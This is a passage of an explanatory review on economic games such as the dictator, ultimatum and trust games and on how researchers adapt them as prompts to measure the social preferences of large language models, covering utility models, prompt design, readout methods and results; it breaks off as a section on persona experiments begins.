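# Economic games as prompts for measuring the social preferences of large language models

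## Social preferences and the games economists use to measure them

Economic games are short decision problems in which one person's choice changes how much money another person receives. In the best known, the dictator game, a participant gets a sum of money and decides how much of it to pass to a stranger, who has no say. Experimental economists have used such games for more than forty years to study fairness, generosity and retaliation. In the past few years researchers have also given the games as written prompts to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They treat the replies as evidence of how a model weighs other people's payoffs against the payoff the game assigns to it.

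Economists use games to infer social preferences, which are concerns for other people's outcomes or conduct, from choices that require a player to give something up. In *Social Preferences*, a review of three decades of this research, Fehr and Charness (2024) define these preferences using a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. A selfish person's utility depends only on their own payoff, while the utility of someone with a social preference also depends on at least one other player's payoff. A higher payoff for the other player can lower that utility, so someone who pays to make a rival poorer also has a social preference.

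A distributional preference is a social preference over how payoffs are divided, regardless of what anyone did before. Inequality aversion, the most studied example, is a willingness to give up payoff to reduce the gap between one's own payoff and another's. Reciprocity means rewarding kind acts and punishing unkind ones, so it depends on past behavior. It is direct when the act affected the chooser and indirect when it affected a third party. Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Why social preferences matter*, add that reciprocity does not depend on expecting future gain, unlike the tit-for-tat of people who expect to meet again.

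### Why economists look at costly choices

Economists measure social preferences with games rather than cheaper survey questions because people can say they are generous without giving anything up. Some generous acts also require no sacrifice. *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) reports 29 small games played by 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. In one game, 26 people chose between 400 points for each player and an option that kept their own 400 but gave the other player 750. Sixty-nine percent took the second option, but a person with no interest in the other player could have chosen it too, since their own points were the same either way. In another version, the generous option gave the chooser only 375 points, and about half of the 80 people who faced it still took it. Their choice is better evidence of a social preference because they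 gave up 25 points so that a stranger could have 350 more.

Charness and Rabin also asked Barcelona students how they would act in hypothetical games. Some of those answers suggested more dislike of unequal payoffs than the paid choices did. They mention this only in passing and give no figures, so the size of the gap is unclear, but it is a reason not to treat stated and paid choices as interchangeable.

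### The main games

- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with a passive recipient, and any gift points to a distributional preference.
- In an allocation task, the chooser picks between fixed pairs of payoffs, and a series of pairs at different prices shows how much weight the other person's payoff carries.
- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split that the responder can accept or turn down, leaving both with nothing; turning down a low offer suggests inequality aversion or direct reciprocity.
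- In the trust game, one player sends money that the experimenter multiplies on the way, and the amount the second player sends back serves as a measure of reciprocity.
- In the gift exchange game, an "employer" sets a wage and a "worker" then picks a costly level of effort, so that extra effort for a higher wage looks like reciprocity.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect, and because defecting always pays the individual more, cooperation suggests concern for the other's payoff.
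- In the public goods game, group members put tokens into a common pot that the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally, so that contributing, which costs the contributor, suggests concern for the group.
- In the third-party punishment game, an onlooker can pay to reduce the earnings of a dictator who gave little, which is a test of indirect reciprocity.

People depart from self-interest in all of these games. According to Fehr and Charness, dictators typically give away around 20 percent of the money, and ultimatum responders end up with roughly 40 percent. Pure self-interest predicts close to nothing in both cases. Many of these behaviours persist at stakes as high as $10,000.

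### Wants, expectations and mistakes

A choice in a game reflects what the chooser wants, but it can also reflect what they expect others to do, and it can be a mistake.

A proposer who offers 40 percent in the ultimatum game may think that split is fair, or she may be entirely selfish and expect the responder to reject anything lower. Her motive can't be determined from the offer alone. Charness and Rabin ran into this problem with the first movers in their two-stage games. Given how second movers behaved, 27 percent of first movers took an action that lowered their own expected earnings. But some of them may have guessed wrong about the other player, and without knowing their beliefs, Charness and Rabin could not reach firm conclusions about their motives.

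Expectations can make kind players look selfish, as well as make selfish players look kind. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) shows the first effect in a purely theoretical model of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player puts some positive weight on the other's payoff. Whether they cooperate depends on what each believes about the other's altruism. When the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to exploit, the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about how altruistic people are can support either full cooperation or none. A cooperation rate is therefore a poor measure of altruism unless the researcher also knows what the players expected.

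It helps to distinguish elicitation tasks from strategic games. An elicitation task is a one-shot choice designed to isolate a preference, with no response from another player to anticipate. The dictator game is the standard example. In a strategic game, a player's payoff depends on what others do, so choices reflect beliefs about the other players as well as preferences. The ultimatum game is strategic for the proposer, but the responder already knows the offer and has nothing to predict.

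Mistakes are harder to rule out through experimental design. Fehr and Charness point out that the player of interest always has a simple money-maximising choice, and they count only systematic departures from it as signs of a social preference. That works well when errors cancel out, but in the dictator game they can't. Nobody can give less than zero, so a confused participant who picks an amount at random looks generous.

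One remedy is to put the errors into the statistical model. Charness and Rabin assume that the probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is

P(1) = exp(γu₁) / [exp(γu₁) + exp(γu₂)]

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the two options and γ (gamma) measures precision. At γ = 0 the choice is a coin flip. As γ grows, the chooser picks the better option almost every time, and costly errors become rarer than cheap ones. To use the formula a researcher needs a formula for u, and two have become standard.

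### Two models of what people want

The first comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two players it reads

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the chooser's own payoff and y is the other player's. The second term applies only when the chooser is behind, and α (alpha) sets how much utility the chooser loses for each unit of the gap. The third applies only when the chooser is ahead, and β (beta) sets the loss for each unit of that gap. With more than two players, the model averages the gaps across the other players. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between 0 and 1 and that α is at least as large as β, because people mind being behind more than being ahead.

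The values of α and β imply specific choices. A player who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. A player who is behind and has α = 4 is willing to give up a dollar if doing so costs the other player $1.25. An ultimatum responder offered a share s below one half gets a utility of s − α(1 − 2s) from accepting and zero from refusing, so they reject any share below α/(1 + 2α). That threshold is a third of the money at α = 1 and 44 percent at α = 4. The formula predicts that a dictator gives nothing if β is below 0.5 and exactly half if β is above it. In experiments, dictators often give an amount in between, and Fehr and Schmidt accept that some people's dislike of being ahead is probably not linear.

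The model also explains why fair-minded people can act as if they were selfish. Fehr and Charness give the example of a proposer who offers 3 percent of the money to two competing responders, one of whom will get it. Suppose the total is 100 and a responder expects her rival to accept. If she refuses, she has 0, the proposer has 97 and the rival has 3, for a utility of −50α. If she accepts and gets the money, her utility is 3 − 47α − 1.5β, which is higher for every permitted α and β. A random draw decides who gets the 3 if both accept, so accepting gives her a higher expected utility than refusing. She therefore accepts however much she dislikes inequality, and her acceptance can't be used to estimate α.

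Charness and Rabin thought that this model had the wrong motive. In their alternative, people care about the total payoff and about whoever is worst off:

V = (1 − λ)·x + λ·[δ·min(x, y) + (1 − δ)·(x + y)]

The parameter λ (lambda) ranges from 0 (pure self-interest) to 1 (complete impartiality). The parameter δ (delta) sets how social concern is divided between the smallest payoff, min(x, y), and the total, x + y. With more players, the minimum and the total include everyone's payoffs.

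Both models can be written as a weighted average of the two players' payoffs. The weight on the other player's payoff is ρ (rho) when the chooser is ahead and σ (sigma) when the chooser is behind. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, ρ = β and σ = −α. In the Charness–Rabin model, both weights are zero or positive, and ρ is at least as large as σ. Both models therefore predict that people who are ahead will help those behind. The Fehr–Schmidt model predicts that people who are behind will pay to lower the other player's payoff, whereas the Charness–Rabin model predicts that they may pay a little to raise it further.

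The participants who gave up 25 points to put a stranger 375 points ahead of them fit the second model and contradict the first. Charness and Rabin also let 36 people choose either 200 points for themselves and 800 for the other player, or nothing for both, and all 36 took the points. When the other player had first passed up an equal split, 6 of 58 people chose nothing for both. Charness and Rabin's formula based only on the distribution of payoffs cannot produce those refusals, so they add reciprocity, which lowers the weight on the other player's payoff when that player has behaved badly.

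Fitting the model without the reciprocity term to all the second-mover choices in their data gives ρ = 0.42 and a σ that is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so on average people who were behind neither helped nor harmed the other player. If people are assumed to be purely self-interested, the best-fitting precision parameter γ is 0.004, which means a person picks an option worth 100 points more only 60 percent of the time. Adding ρ and σ raises γ to 0.014 and that figure to 80 percent, because part of what looked like error was concern for the other player.

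Later work again tends to support inequality aversion. Fehr and Charness summarise a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) of 297 estimates from 41 articles, with a mean σ of −0.53 and a mean ρ of 0.33. But σ is −0.27 in dictator experiments and −0.73 in strategic games, and a pure distributional preference should not nearly triple in strength when the game changes. The most likely explanation is that σ also reflects rivalry and retaliation in strategic games, which makes the dictator estimates the safer guide to preferences over payoffs alone.

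### What makes a human session informative

These inferences require participants to play for real money. Charness and Rabin had each person make between two and eight choices and told them that one or two outcomes, drawn at random afterwards, would determine their pay, so any choice could affect what they earned. Participants earned an average of about $9 in Barcelona and $16 in Berkeley.

The counterpart has to be a real, anonymous person. Fehr and Charness explain that one-shot play between strangers rules out reputation and hoped-for favours as motives, though they concede that it also removes much of what matters in actual social relations. Charness and Rabin seated two groups on opposite sides of a large room and changed the pairings between rounds. Random assignment to roles also matters. Fehr and Schmidt treat the equal split as the fair one because participants arrive as equals who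 know nothing about each other.

Participants also have to understand the game and believe what the experimenter tells them. Many laboratories require people to pass a short quiz before they start. Charness and Rabin read the instructions aloud and wrote the result of every combination of choices on a blackboard. Experimental economics has a strong convention against deception, because a gift is weak evidence of social preferences if the giver suspects the recipient is fictional. In two of the Charness and Rabin games, a player had to choose without knowing her own fixed payoff. The experimenters wrote the figure on the back of a sheet of paper and left it on a table in full view, to show participants that their choices would not change it. There is serious doubt that a text prompt can reproduce any of these conditions.

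### How a language model produces a reply

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. It computes a probability for each possible next token from all the tokens so far; the software samples one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Raising a setting called temperature makes the sampling more random, so less likely tokens are chosen more often. The text usually opens with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions and may set a role or a character. Researchers often ask for a chain of thought, step-by-step text that the model writes before its final answer. These steps can change the answer because every token depends on all the earlier ones. The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Developers then train it further, a stage often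 called alignment, to make its replies more helpful and less harmful.

When a model "gives" 40 dollars out of 100, the 40 is sampled from a probability distribution over text. The sampling rule has the same algebraic form as the choice rule with γ above, with temperature in the role of 1/γ, but it operates on token scores, which need not track payoffs. In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) gave dictator games to eight models. They use words such as "self-interest" and "reciprocity" as labels for statistical regularities in the output and do not claim that intentions or awareness lie behind them.

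### Two reasons to run the games on models

Leng and Yuan describe two uses for the results. Companies increasingly let models act on people's behalf, in tasks that can include allocating resources and negotiating, and buyers and developers want to know beforehand how a model will treat the other parties. Social scientists want to use models in place of human subjects, to pilot experiments or populate simulations of a market or a policy.

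These uses call for different evidence. A deployed model's behaviour in the game has to carry over to its job, whether or not it resembles a person's. A model that stands in for people has to match the variety among them as well as their average, so one that split every sum equally would be no use as a sample of humans. The mix of preferences also differs between populations, so researchers who claim that a model plays "like a human" need to specify which humans. In the studies that Fehr and Charness review, 29 to 58 percent of students are classified as selfish, against 5 to 20 percent in broad population samples. Inequality-averse people make up 7 to 12 percent of students and 23 to 68 percent of the wider public.

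## How a laboratory task becomes a prompt

A language model receives only text, without a laboratory setting. The scenario state is all the text it receives before it chooses: the role, counterpart, rules, payoffs, history and reply format. Whatever makes the choice informative has to come from this text or from the assumptions that training leads the model to make about what the text omits.

### The state, the reasoning and the choice

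Leng and Yuan built a framework around this idea called State-Understanding-Value-Action (SUVA). The state is the prompt. The understanding is the part of the chain of thought that restates the task, and the values are the motives stated in the chain of thought, such as fairness or self-interest. The action is the final choice. They adapted the scheme from a psychological account in which people act on beliefs, desires and intentions, but they don't use those terms for language models.

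SUVA treats a reply as two draws from the model's probability distribution:

U, V ~ P_θ(U, V | S)

A ~ P_θ(A | U, V, S)

Here "~" means "sampled from", the vertical bar means "given", and θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters. The model first produces reasoning from the prompt, then a choice from the prompt and the reasoning.

This is a simplification, because the choice also depends on words in the reply that fit no category. Leng and Yuan assign the labels U and V afterwards, using another model to sort the sentences, so the second formula is only as accurate as those labels.

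The formulas also imply that a prompt doesn't have a single answer. The probability of a choice given the prompt alone is a sum over all the reasoning that might come before it:

P_θ(A | S) = Σ P_θ(A | U, V, S) · P_θ(U, V | S)

Nobody can list every possible chain of thought, so researchers who ask for one have to collect several replies and count. Leng and Yuan's general measure of a preference is an average of averages:

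preference statistic = average over states S of [average over sampled replies to S of f(A)]

The function f turns a choice into a number, for example 1 when the model picks the option that is better for the other person and 0 otherwise. (Leng and Yuan also let f stand for a regression coefficient.) The inner average reduces the effect of randomness in the replies, and the outer average reduces the effect of any single, arbitrary set of payoffs. The result depends on the list of prompts as well as the model, so the same model can get a different score on a different list.

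### What a game prompt contains

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a very short prompt to have a small Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, play the dictator game. The system prompt reads "You are a decision maker. You are paired with another player." The task is "to decide how to divide $100". The model must reply with only an integer x, where $x goes to the other player and the model keeps the rest.

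| Part of the prompt | What the wording fixes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role | The model makes the decision | Whether it is deciding as a person, a company or an AI |
| Counterpart | There is one other player | Whether that player is human, a stranger, rich or poor |
| Rules | The model divides a sum | Whether the other player can object |
| Payoffs | Each dollar given costs a dollar | Where the $100 came from and whether anyone will pay it |
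| History | Nothing | Whether the two have met before or will meet again |
| Permitted actions | A whole number | The lowest and highest acceptable numbers |
| Reply format | The number alone | How the model arrived at it |

Zhang and colleagues describe the recipient as anonymous, but the prompt leaves this out, along with the fact that the recipient has no say. Someone who knows the dictator game will assume both. A model might instead answer 50 as if playing an ultimatum game, where a low offer risks rejection, and nobody could tell from the number alone which game it was answering. The verb may matter too, since "divide" hints at sharing. Zhang and colleagues also try "allocate", as well as endowments of $20, $70 and $128.

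With a prompt this short, researchers can change one word and know exactly what changed. Zhang and colleagues put either "generous" or "selfish" before "decision maker" and keep the rest of the prompt the same, a design known as a minimal pair.

Adding a rule or two also turns the template into an ultimatum, trust or public goods game. In a variant of the dictator game, the other player receives $4 instead of $1 for each dollar given. In the trust game, each dollar sent becomes $3. The public goods version has four players with $20 each, and every player receives half of the total contributed. A contributed dollar therefore returns 50 cents to the contributor and $2 to the group as a whole.

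Leng and Yuan's prompt gives more detail. In the system prompt, which follows the setup of Charness and Rabin's experiments, they ask the model to imagine being a laboratory participant. They tell it that it will receive $5 for taking part, plus money that depends on the decisions, and that it will be paired anonymously with one other person. In the task text, the model is person B and chooses between options B1 and B2. They specify that person A has no choice and list what each person receives under each option. The model has to reason briefly and then put its answer between markers.

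Even here, the payoffs are numbers such as 400, with no unit or exchange rate. Next to a $5 participation fee, 400 could mean $400 or 400 points worth a few dollars.

### Counting the states

A choice from one menu of payoffs is usually compatible with several motives, so Leng and Yuan vary the payoffs systematically. Each menu shows what the model and the other person would each get under options B1 and B2. Each of these four payoffs can be 0, 200, 400 or 600, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible menus. Removing the 16 (4 × 4) menus in which B1 and B2 are identical leaves 240. Each model answers every menu five times, which makes 1,200 runs per model.

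This grid contains every menu twice, with the options in opposite positions. A model that always answered B1 would choose each option equally often, so its answers would not look like generosity or selfishness.

But relatively few of the menus put a price on kindness. The 240 states break down as follows:

- In 72, the option that is better for the other person is worse for the model.
- In 72, the same option is better for both.
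- In 48, only the other person's payoff differs between the options.
- In 48, only the model's own payoff differs.

Helping requires the model to give up points in only 30 percent of the states. The other states can still show whether it would accept a lower payoff to close a gap, but they provide little evidence of whether it would give up points to help.

For reciprocity, Leng and Yuan keep only menus whose options give the other person different amounts, and where the option that helps that person doesn't also pay the model more. That leaves 120 menus, the 72 where helping is costly and the 48 where it is free. Each appears with two histories, and person A behaved helpfully in one and harmfully in the other. Five replies to each of these 240 prompts again make 1,200 runs. A test of indirect reciprocity, where the model plays a person C who learns how A treated B, takes another 1,200.

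The mix of payoff sets affects the scores. A model that always helps when helping is free and never otherwise would choose the helpful option in 48 of the 120 sets, or 40 percent. If Leng and Yuan had left out the sets where helping is free, the same model would score zero. Their reciprocity measure is less affected by the mix because it subtracts the rate of helping after harmful acts from the rate after helpful ones. This model would score zero on that measure with or without those sets.

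The reciprocity prompts have a different weakness. Person A's options carry the same payoffs as the model's with the roles reversed, so whatever A would earn from A1, the model earns from B1. This neatly gives the model the same choice that A faced, but it also means that if A1 helped the model, B1 returns the favor, and if A1 was harmful, so is B1. A model that copied the digit from the history would therefore get a perfect reciprocity score. Swapping the positions of the options doesn't solve this, because the digit moves with the payoffs. Leng and Yuan could have broken the link by reversing the model's labels in half of the prompts.

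The tests of group identity are the largest part of the design. Leng and Yuan add text that assigns the model to a group and a sentence that places person A in the same group or a different one. They use four methods of grouping, based on a colored slip drawn from an envelope, a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, a hometown, or a school. The slips and the paintings follow an established technique in social psychology, which sorts people on trivial grounds to see whether membership alone changes how they treat one another. Here nobody draws a slip, and the result is written into the prompt. The tests require 240 menus × 2 group relations × 4 methods × 5 replies, or 9,600 runs.

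That makes 13,200 runs per model and 105,600 across the eight models, all of them versions from 2023 and 2024. Charness and Rabin's participants made fewer than 4,000 choices in total. This comparison makes the newer study look stronger than it is, because its runs are repeated readings of only eight systems. Its error bars reflect variation across menus and sampled replies, not across a population of models or people.

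### Scripted partners and separate conversations

These games have no real counterpart, so Leng and Yuan script that player's part. This makes little difference to the rules of a dictator game, because the recipient does nothing. In the reciprocity tests, scripting has an advantage because every payoff set can appear equally often with a kind and an unkind person A. A human laboratory that avoids deception depends on what its first movers actually do, and some of the moves the researchers want to study may hardly ever occur.

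In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) pair the model with a scripted partner in games of up to five rounds. In each round, each player receives 10 tokens and chooses a number from 0 to 10, such as a contribution to a shared fund. The partner follows a fixed rule, which the prompt states. For example, it might always choose the same number or copy the model's previous choice.

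Disclosing the partner's rule in the prompt helps to separate a model's preferences from its expectations, because its choices depend less on predictions about the partner. They still depend on working out what the rule implies over several rounds, so a planning mistake can look like a preference. Human contribution rates are a poor benchmark for these games, because people usually play without knowing what a stranger will do.

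Researchers also have to decide which earlier exchanges to include in each prompt, because in this kind of experiment an earlier exchange can affect a later reply only if the new prompt contains it. Abels and colleagues start each game with a fresh context but keep a shared history across the rounds within a game.

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) use the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or end the game. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 every turn. A player who ends the game takes three quarters of the pot and leaves the rest to the other. The researchers ask the model for a separate decision at each of six points, alternating between the two roles and including the earlier moves in the prompt.

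Economists call this the strategy method. It describes every way the game could go without anyone having to play it. For example, the probability that the game ends at the third move is

P(end at 3) = P(pass at 1) × P(pass at 2) × P(take at 3)

When human players take turns in real time and the game ends at the first move, the experimenter doesn't learn what they would have done at the fifth. Zhang and colleagues avoid a similar problem in the ultimatum game by asking the responder only for its minimum acceptable offer, which determines its reply to every possible proposal.

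The drawback is that the model may almost never produce such a history itself. By the third move, the prompt records that the model passed at the first. Some of the eight models that Saponara and colleagues tested take the money with near certainty at most points in the game, so the later questions are about how to continue after a decision these models would hardly ever make.

Separate prompts also remove any consistency between answers. Saponara and colleagues measure social value orientation (SVO), a score for how much weight a chooser gives another's payoff relative to their own. The score comes from six allocation questions with nine options each. They obtain the probabilities for each question separately and multiply them to get a probability for each of the 9⁶ = 531,441 possible sets of answers.

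Suppose, for simplicity, that each question had only a selfish and a generous option, and the model picked each half of the time. If we treat the answers as independent, only one set of answers in 32 would be entirely selfish or entirely generous. But a population made up half of consistently selfish people and half of consistently generous ones would give the same percentages on every question. Multiplying the probabilities would make that population look as if most people mixed selfish and generous choices, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the model to represent human variety.

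### Turning a reply into a number

Leng and Yuan let the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Zhang et al. and Saponara et al. forbid any explanation and read the probabilities the model assigns to its first token.

Zhang and colleagues take the ten most likely tokens and keep those that are valid amounts between zero and the endowment. They rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, then compute the average gift. If the model puts 60 percent on "50", 20 percent on "40", 10 percent on "0" and the rest on words, the average is (0.60 × 50 + 0.20 × 40 + 0.10 × 0) / 0.90, or about $42. Saponara and colleagues do much the same with the five most likely tokens. They label the two moves X and Y in the prompt to avoid the words "take" and "pass".

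This approach takes little compute and removes random variation from sampling, but it doesn't suit every model. Each answer has to be identifiable from a single token, so a model that writes 45 as a "4" followed by a "5" would need an extra step. The researcher also needs access to the probabilities and a way to switch off any reasoning before the answer. Saponara and colleagues could include only models that offered both.

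When Leng and Yuan dropped the request to reason step by step for three of their models, the measured preferences shifted in different directions depending on the model. Scores from forced one-token replies are therefore not interchangeable with scores from reasoned replies, even if the prompts are otherwise identical.

When a model answers in free text, the researcher must choose a temperature and a number of repetitions. At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures make the likeliest token even likelier, because they raise the odds between any two tokens to the power of 1 divided by the temperature. If a model favors B1 over B2 by 60 to 40, a temperature of 0.2 makes the split roughly 88 to 12. Leng and Yuan collect five replies per prompt at 0.2 for their main results, so a mild leaning can look like a firm preference, and several of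 the replies may well be the same. When the model reasons first, the sharpening applies to every token of the reasoning too, and its effect on the final choice is much harder to work out. Leng and Yuan analyze the reasoning paths separately, using 200 replies per prompt at a temperature of 1.

Abels and colleagues generate 500 scenarios for each game, then run 100 of them ten times and the other 400 once, for a total of 1,400 games per model and persona. The repeated scenarios show how much the model's choices vary when the scenario stays the same, and the rest cover a wider range of situations. This seems better than running every scenario five times, at least when the researcher wants to estimate randomness as well as preferences.

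Some replies don't contain a usable choice. In their regressions on allocation choices, Leng and Yuan code B1 as +1, B2 as −1 and a missing choice as 0, which treats a non-answer as exact indifference. They report that missing choices were rare, so this coding probably did little harm. Rescaling the probabilities assumes instead that the discarded replies would have split in the same way as the valid ones. If a model put 30 percent on X, 10 percent on Y and 60 percent on other tokens, the rescaled score would be 75 percent for X. Readers would not know that the model was unlikely to give a valid answer unless the paper also reported the discarded share.

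### Blinded and unblinded prompts

Experimenters usually hide the purpose of a study from participants, who might otherwise behave as they think the experimenter wants. Similarly, a blinded prompt casts a model as a participant without revealing the experiment's purpose. Saponara and colleagues compare blinded and unblinded prompts. In the blinded prompt, the model is "a participant in a behavioral experiment" and has to make the choice it most prefers. In the unblinded prompt, it is an expert in predicting human decisions and has to predict what a participant would choose.

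According to Saponara and colleagues, George Gui and Olivier Toubia argue against blinding because a model has to infer whatever the prompt leaves out, and it may infer different things in different experimental conditions. For example, a researcher might raise the sum in a dictator game from $20 to $20,000 to study the effect of higher stakes. In the model's training text, $20 may go with classroom experiments and $20,000 with inheritances or business deals. The replies could then differ because the imagined situation changed, even if the stakes had no effect. Human participants are less prone to this because they know they are in a laboratory whatever the amount. Describing the experiment openly leaves the model with less to infer.

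However, the unblinded prompt that Saponara and colleagues use both reveals the purpose and replaces a choice with a prediction. When the two prompts produce different SVO scores, as they do for some models, the comparison can't show which change was responsible. A prompt that explained the purpose but still asked for the model's own choice would help to separate their effects.

The better prompt depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the goal is to simulate people, it makes sense to ask the model to predict their behavior. If the goal is to learn how a deployed model will treat people, the blinded prompt is more useful, because a forecast of human behavior doesn't answer that question. Even then, how a model plays a laboratory participant is an odd proxy for how it acts as a company's assistant.

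### Three rules for designing the prompts

Leng and Yuan set out three rules for their own design. One is standardisation, which means using established games and laboratory instructions. This limits the researchers' freedom to try out wordings until one gives a striking result. The drawback, which applies less to human participants, is that well-known games and their results are public, so a model's training data may include them, and familiar wording could make the results easier to reproduce.

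Contextual variation means changing a game's setting while keeping its core, so that researchers don't mistake a response to one setting for a general preference. The group labels and person A's histories serve this purpose. Leng and Yuan also move the games into three commercial settings: a streaming company's chatbot decides how many free hours to offer after a 24-hour outage, a brand sets an influencer's commission, and a team leader splits a $1,000 award with a colleague who contributed equally.

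Sensitivity analysis means varying settings that researchers had to choose somewhat arbitrarily, such as the temperature, the size of the incentives and whether the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. It tests whether a result holds at more than one setting. The checks that Leng and Yuan list don't include paraphrasing the instructions, so they can't show whether the standard wording causes a result. Zhang and colleagues do reword their minimal pairs, though the changes are small.

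The incentive check also shows why it's worth reading the prompts themselves. Leng and Yuan vary the participant's annual income between $17,000 and $216,056 and describe exchange rates from $0.01 to $10,000 per 100 points. But the template in their appendix multiplies the rate by a fifth of the income. Read literally, it makes 100 points worth $34 at the lowest setting and about $432 million at the highest. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the models were choosing between very large sums in much of a test that was supposed to include trivial stakes.

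## Dividing a sum in the dictator game

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other cannot reject the split. Fear of rejection can explain a gift in the ultimatum game but not in this one, so economists interpret the gift as concern for the recipient.

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) traces the game to a hypothetical question. In 1986, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students whether they would split $20 evenly with another student or keep $18 and give $2. Three quarters chose the even split. In 1994, Robert Forsythe and colleagues offered a wider range of amounts with real money at stake, and the average gift was about 20 percent. Because the options also changed, it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the real money. A language model always answers something like the hypothetical 1986 question, but researchers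 mostly compare its answers with the choices of people who divided real money.

### How much people give

The usual human benchmark is *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), a meta-analysis of 616 experimental conditions in which dictators gave away an average of 28.3 percent of the sum. That is higher than the 20 percent that Fehr and Charness call typical, but giving varies a lot with who the participants are and how anonymous they feel.

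The average gift is a poor guide to what individuals give. Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, takes the human distribution from Engel: about 36 percent of dictators give nothing, 17 percent give exactly half, 5 percent give everything, and the remaining 42 percent or so give some other amount. A model that always gave 28 percent would match Engel's average but behave like very few of the people in the data. These shares vary with the sample. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, collected 94 standard dictator experiments with an average gift of 30.6 percent. In the 41 that reported a full distribution, 26 percent of people gave half.

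Engel also compared two ways of modelling the large group who give nothing. A Tobit model assumes that some of them would take money if the rules let them. A hurdle model treats whether to give and how much to give as separate decisions. Experimenters can easily test the Tobit assumption by letting people take money.

### When dictators can also take

List ran a dictator game with students at the University of Maryland. Everyone received $5, and each dictator received another $5 to keep or pass on. In three other treatments, with different students, dictators could also take money from the other player. In the last of these, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

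| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

It isn't surprising that the average fell, since selfish people could now do better than zero. The surprise is that most of the givers disappeared. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a dictator in this experiment who gives an amount g, up to $2.50, has a utility of

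U = (10 − g) − β[(10 − g) − (5 + g)] = 10 − 5β + (2β − 1)g

If β is above 0.5, utility rises with every dollar given until the payoffs are equal, so the dictator gives $2.50 whether or not taking is possible. If β is below 0.5, she gives nothing in the baseline and takes as much as she can when taking is allowed. The option to take should therefore affect only people who were already giving nothing, and the share of givers should have stayed near 71 percent.

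List thinks people work out which social norm applies partly from the options available. In the standard game, an experimenter has just given the dictator some money and asked about sharing it, and giving nothing is the most selfish thing she can do. When she can also take money, giving nothing is in the middle of the range and looks fairly decent. List admits that the experiment can't identify the mechanism. For example, permission to take might instead make dictators feel entitled to the whole sum. The option to take also didn't make everyone selfish, since two thirds of dictators in the treatment with earned money neither gave nor took.

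The economist Nicholas Bardsley had already run a similar experiment, published in 2008, which List learned of only while his own paper was under review. Bardsley's dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two, and the option to take also reduced giving. Engel's meta-analysis reported no significant effect of take options, but Zhang and Ortmann, in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, traced this to how the meta-analysis had coded those options. Their replication found a significant negative effect.

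The dictator game can also be described as taking without adding any new options. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) reviews experiments in which the recipient starts with the money and the dictator decides how much to take. In some of them, people were more generous than in the standard game. Single words can also matter, as in a set of all-or-nothing dictator games, described by Capraro and colleagues, that differed only in the verb. Five percent of people chose the altruistic option when its verb was "boost", and 29 percent did when the verb for the selfish option was "steal".

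So how much people give depends partly on what the task seems to call for. This complicates using the game to measure a language model's social preferences, because the model has only the wording of the task to respond to.

### What language models give

The first studies used models that are now several generations old, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest, but one of their design ideas is still useful. *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (2023) first checked whether each model would maximise its own payoff when nobody else was affected. This check matters because a model that doesn't favour larger payoffs for itself sacrifices nothing by sharing. The researchers also varied the prompt in case a model was just repeating the largest or smallest number in it. Only the most advanced model they tested acted in its own interest when alone and also shared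 in the dictator game.

*The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 could make choices that matched descriptions such as "altruistic" or "selfish". *Playing games with GPT* (Brookins and DeBacker, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured equal division more than people do.

Later models behave similarly. In *Benevolent Dictators*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave the game to eight models from eight companies, repeating each of ten neutral wordings ten times. Most of the models typically chose an even split. Claude 3 Haiku and a DeepSeek model almost always did, even when the $10 was replaced with another currency, liters of water or kilograms of rice. When the other models chose an uneven split, they usually gave away more than half, which people rarely do. The exception was a small version of Qwen 2.5, which more often kept the larger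 share.

With Zhang and colleagues' neutral prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave away an average of 46.4 percent of the sum. Adding the word "generous" raised the average only to 49.1 percent, while "selfish" lowered it to 22.1 percent, which is still almost as much as the average human dictator gives.

### Ma's experiment with personas

Averages like these come from prompts with almost no information about the players. Ma asked whether models behave more like people when the prompt gives them a human identity. Ma tested ten models: GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3 families.

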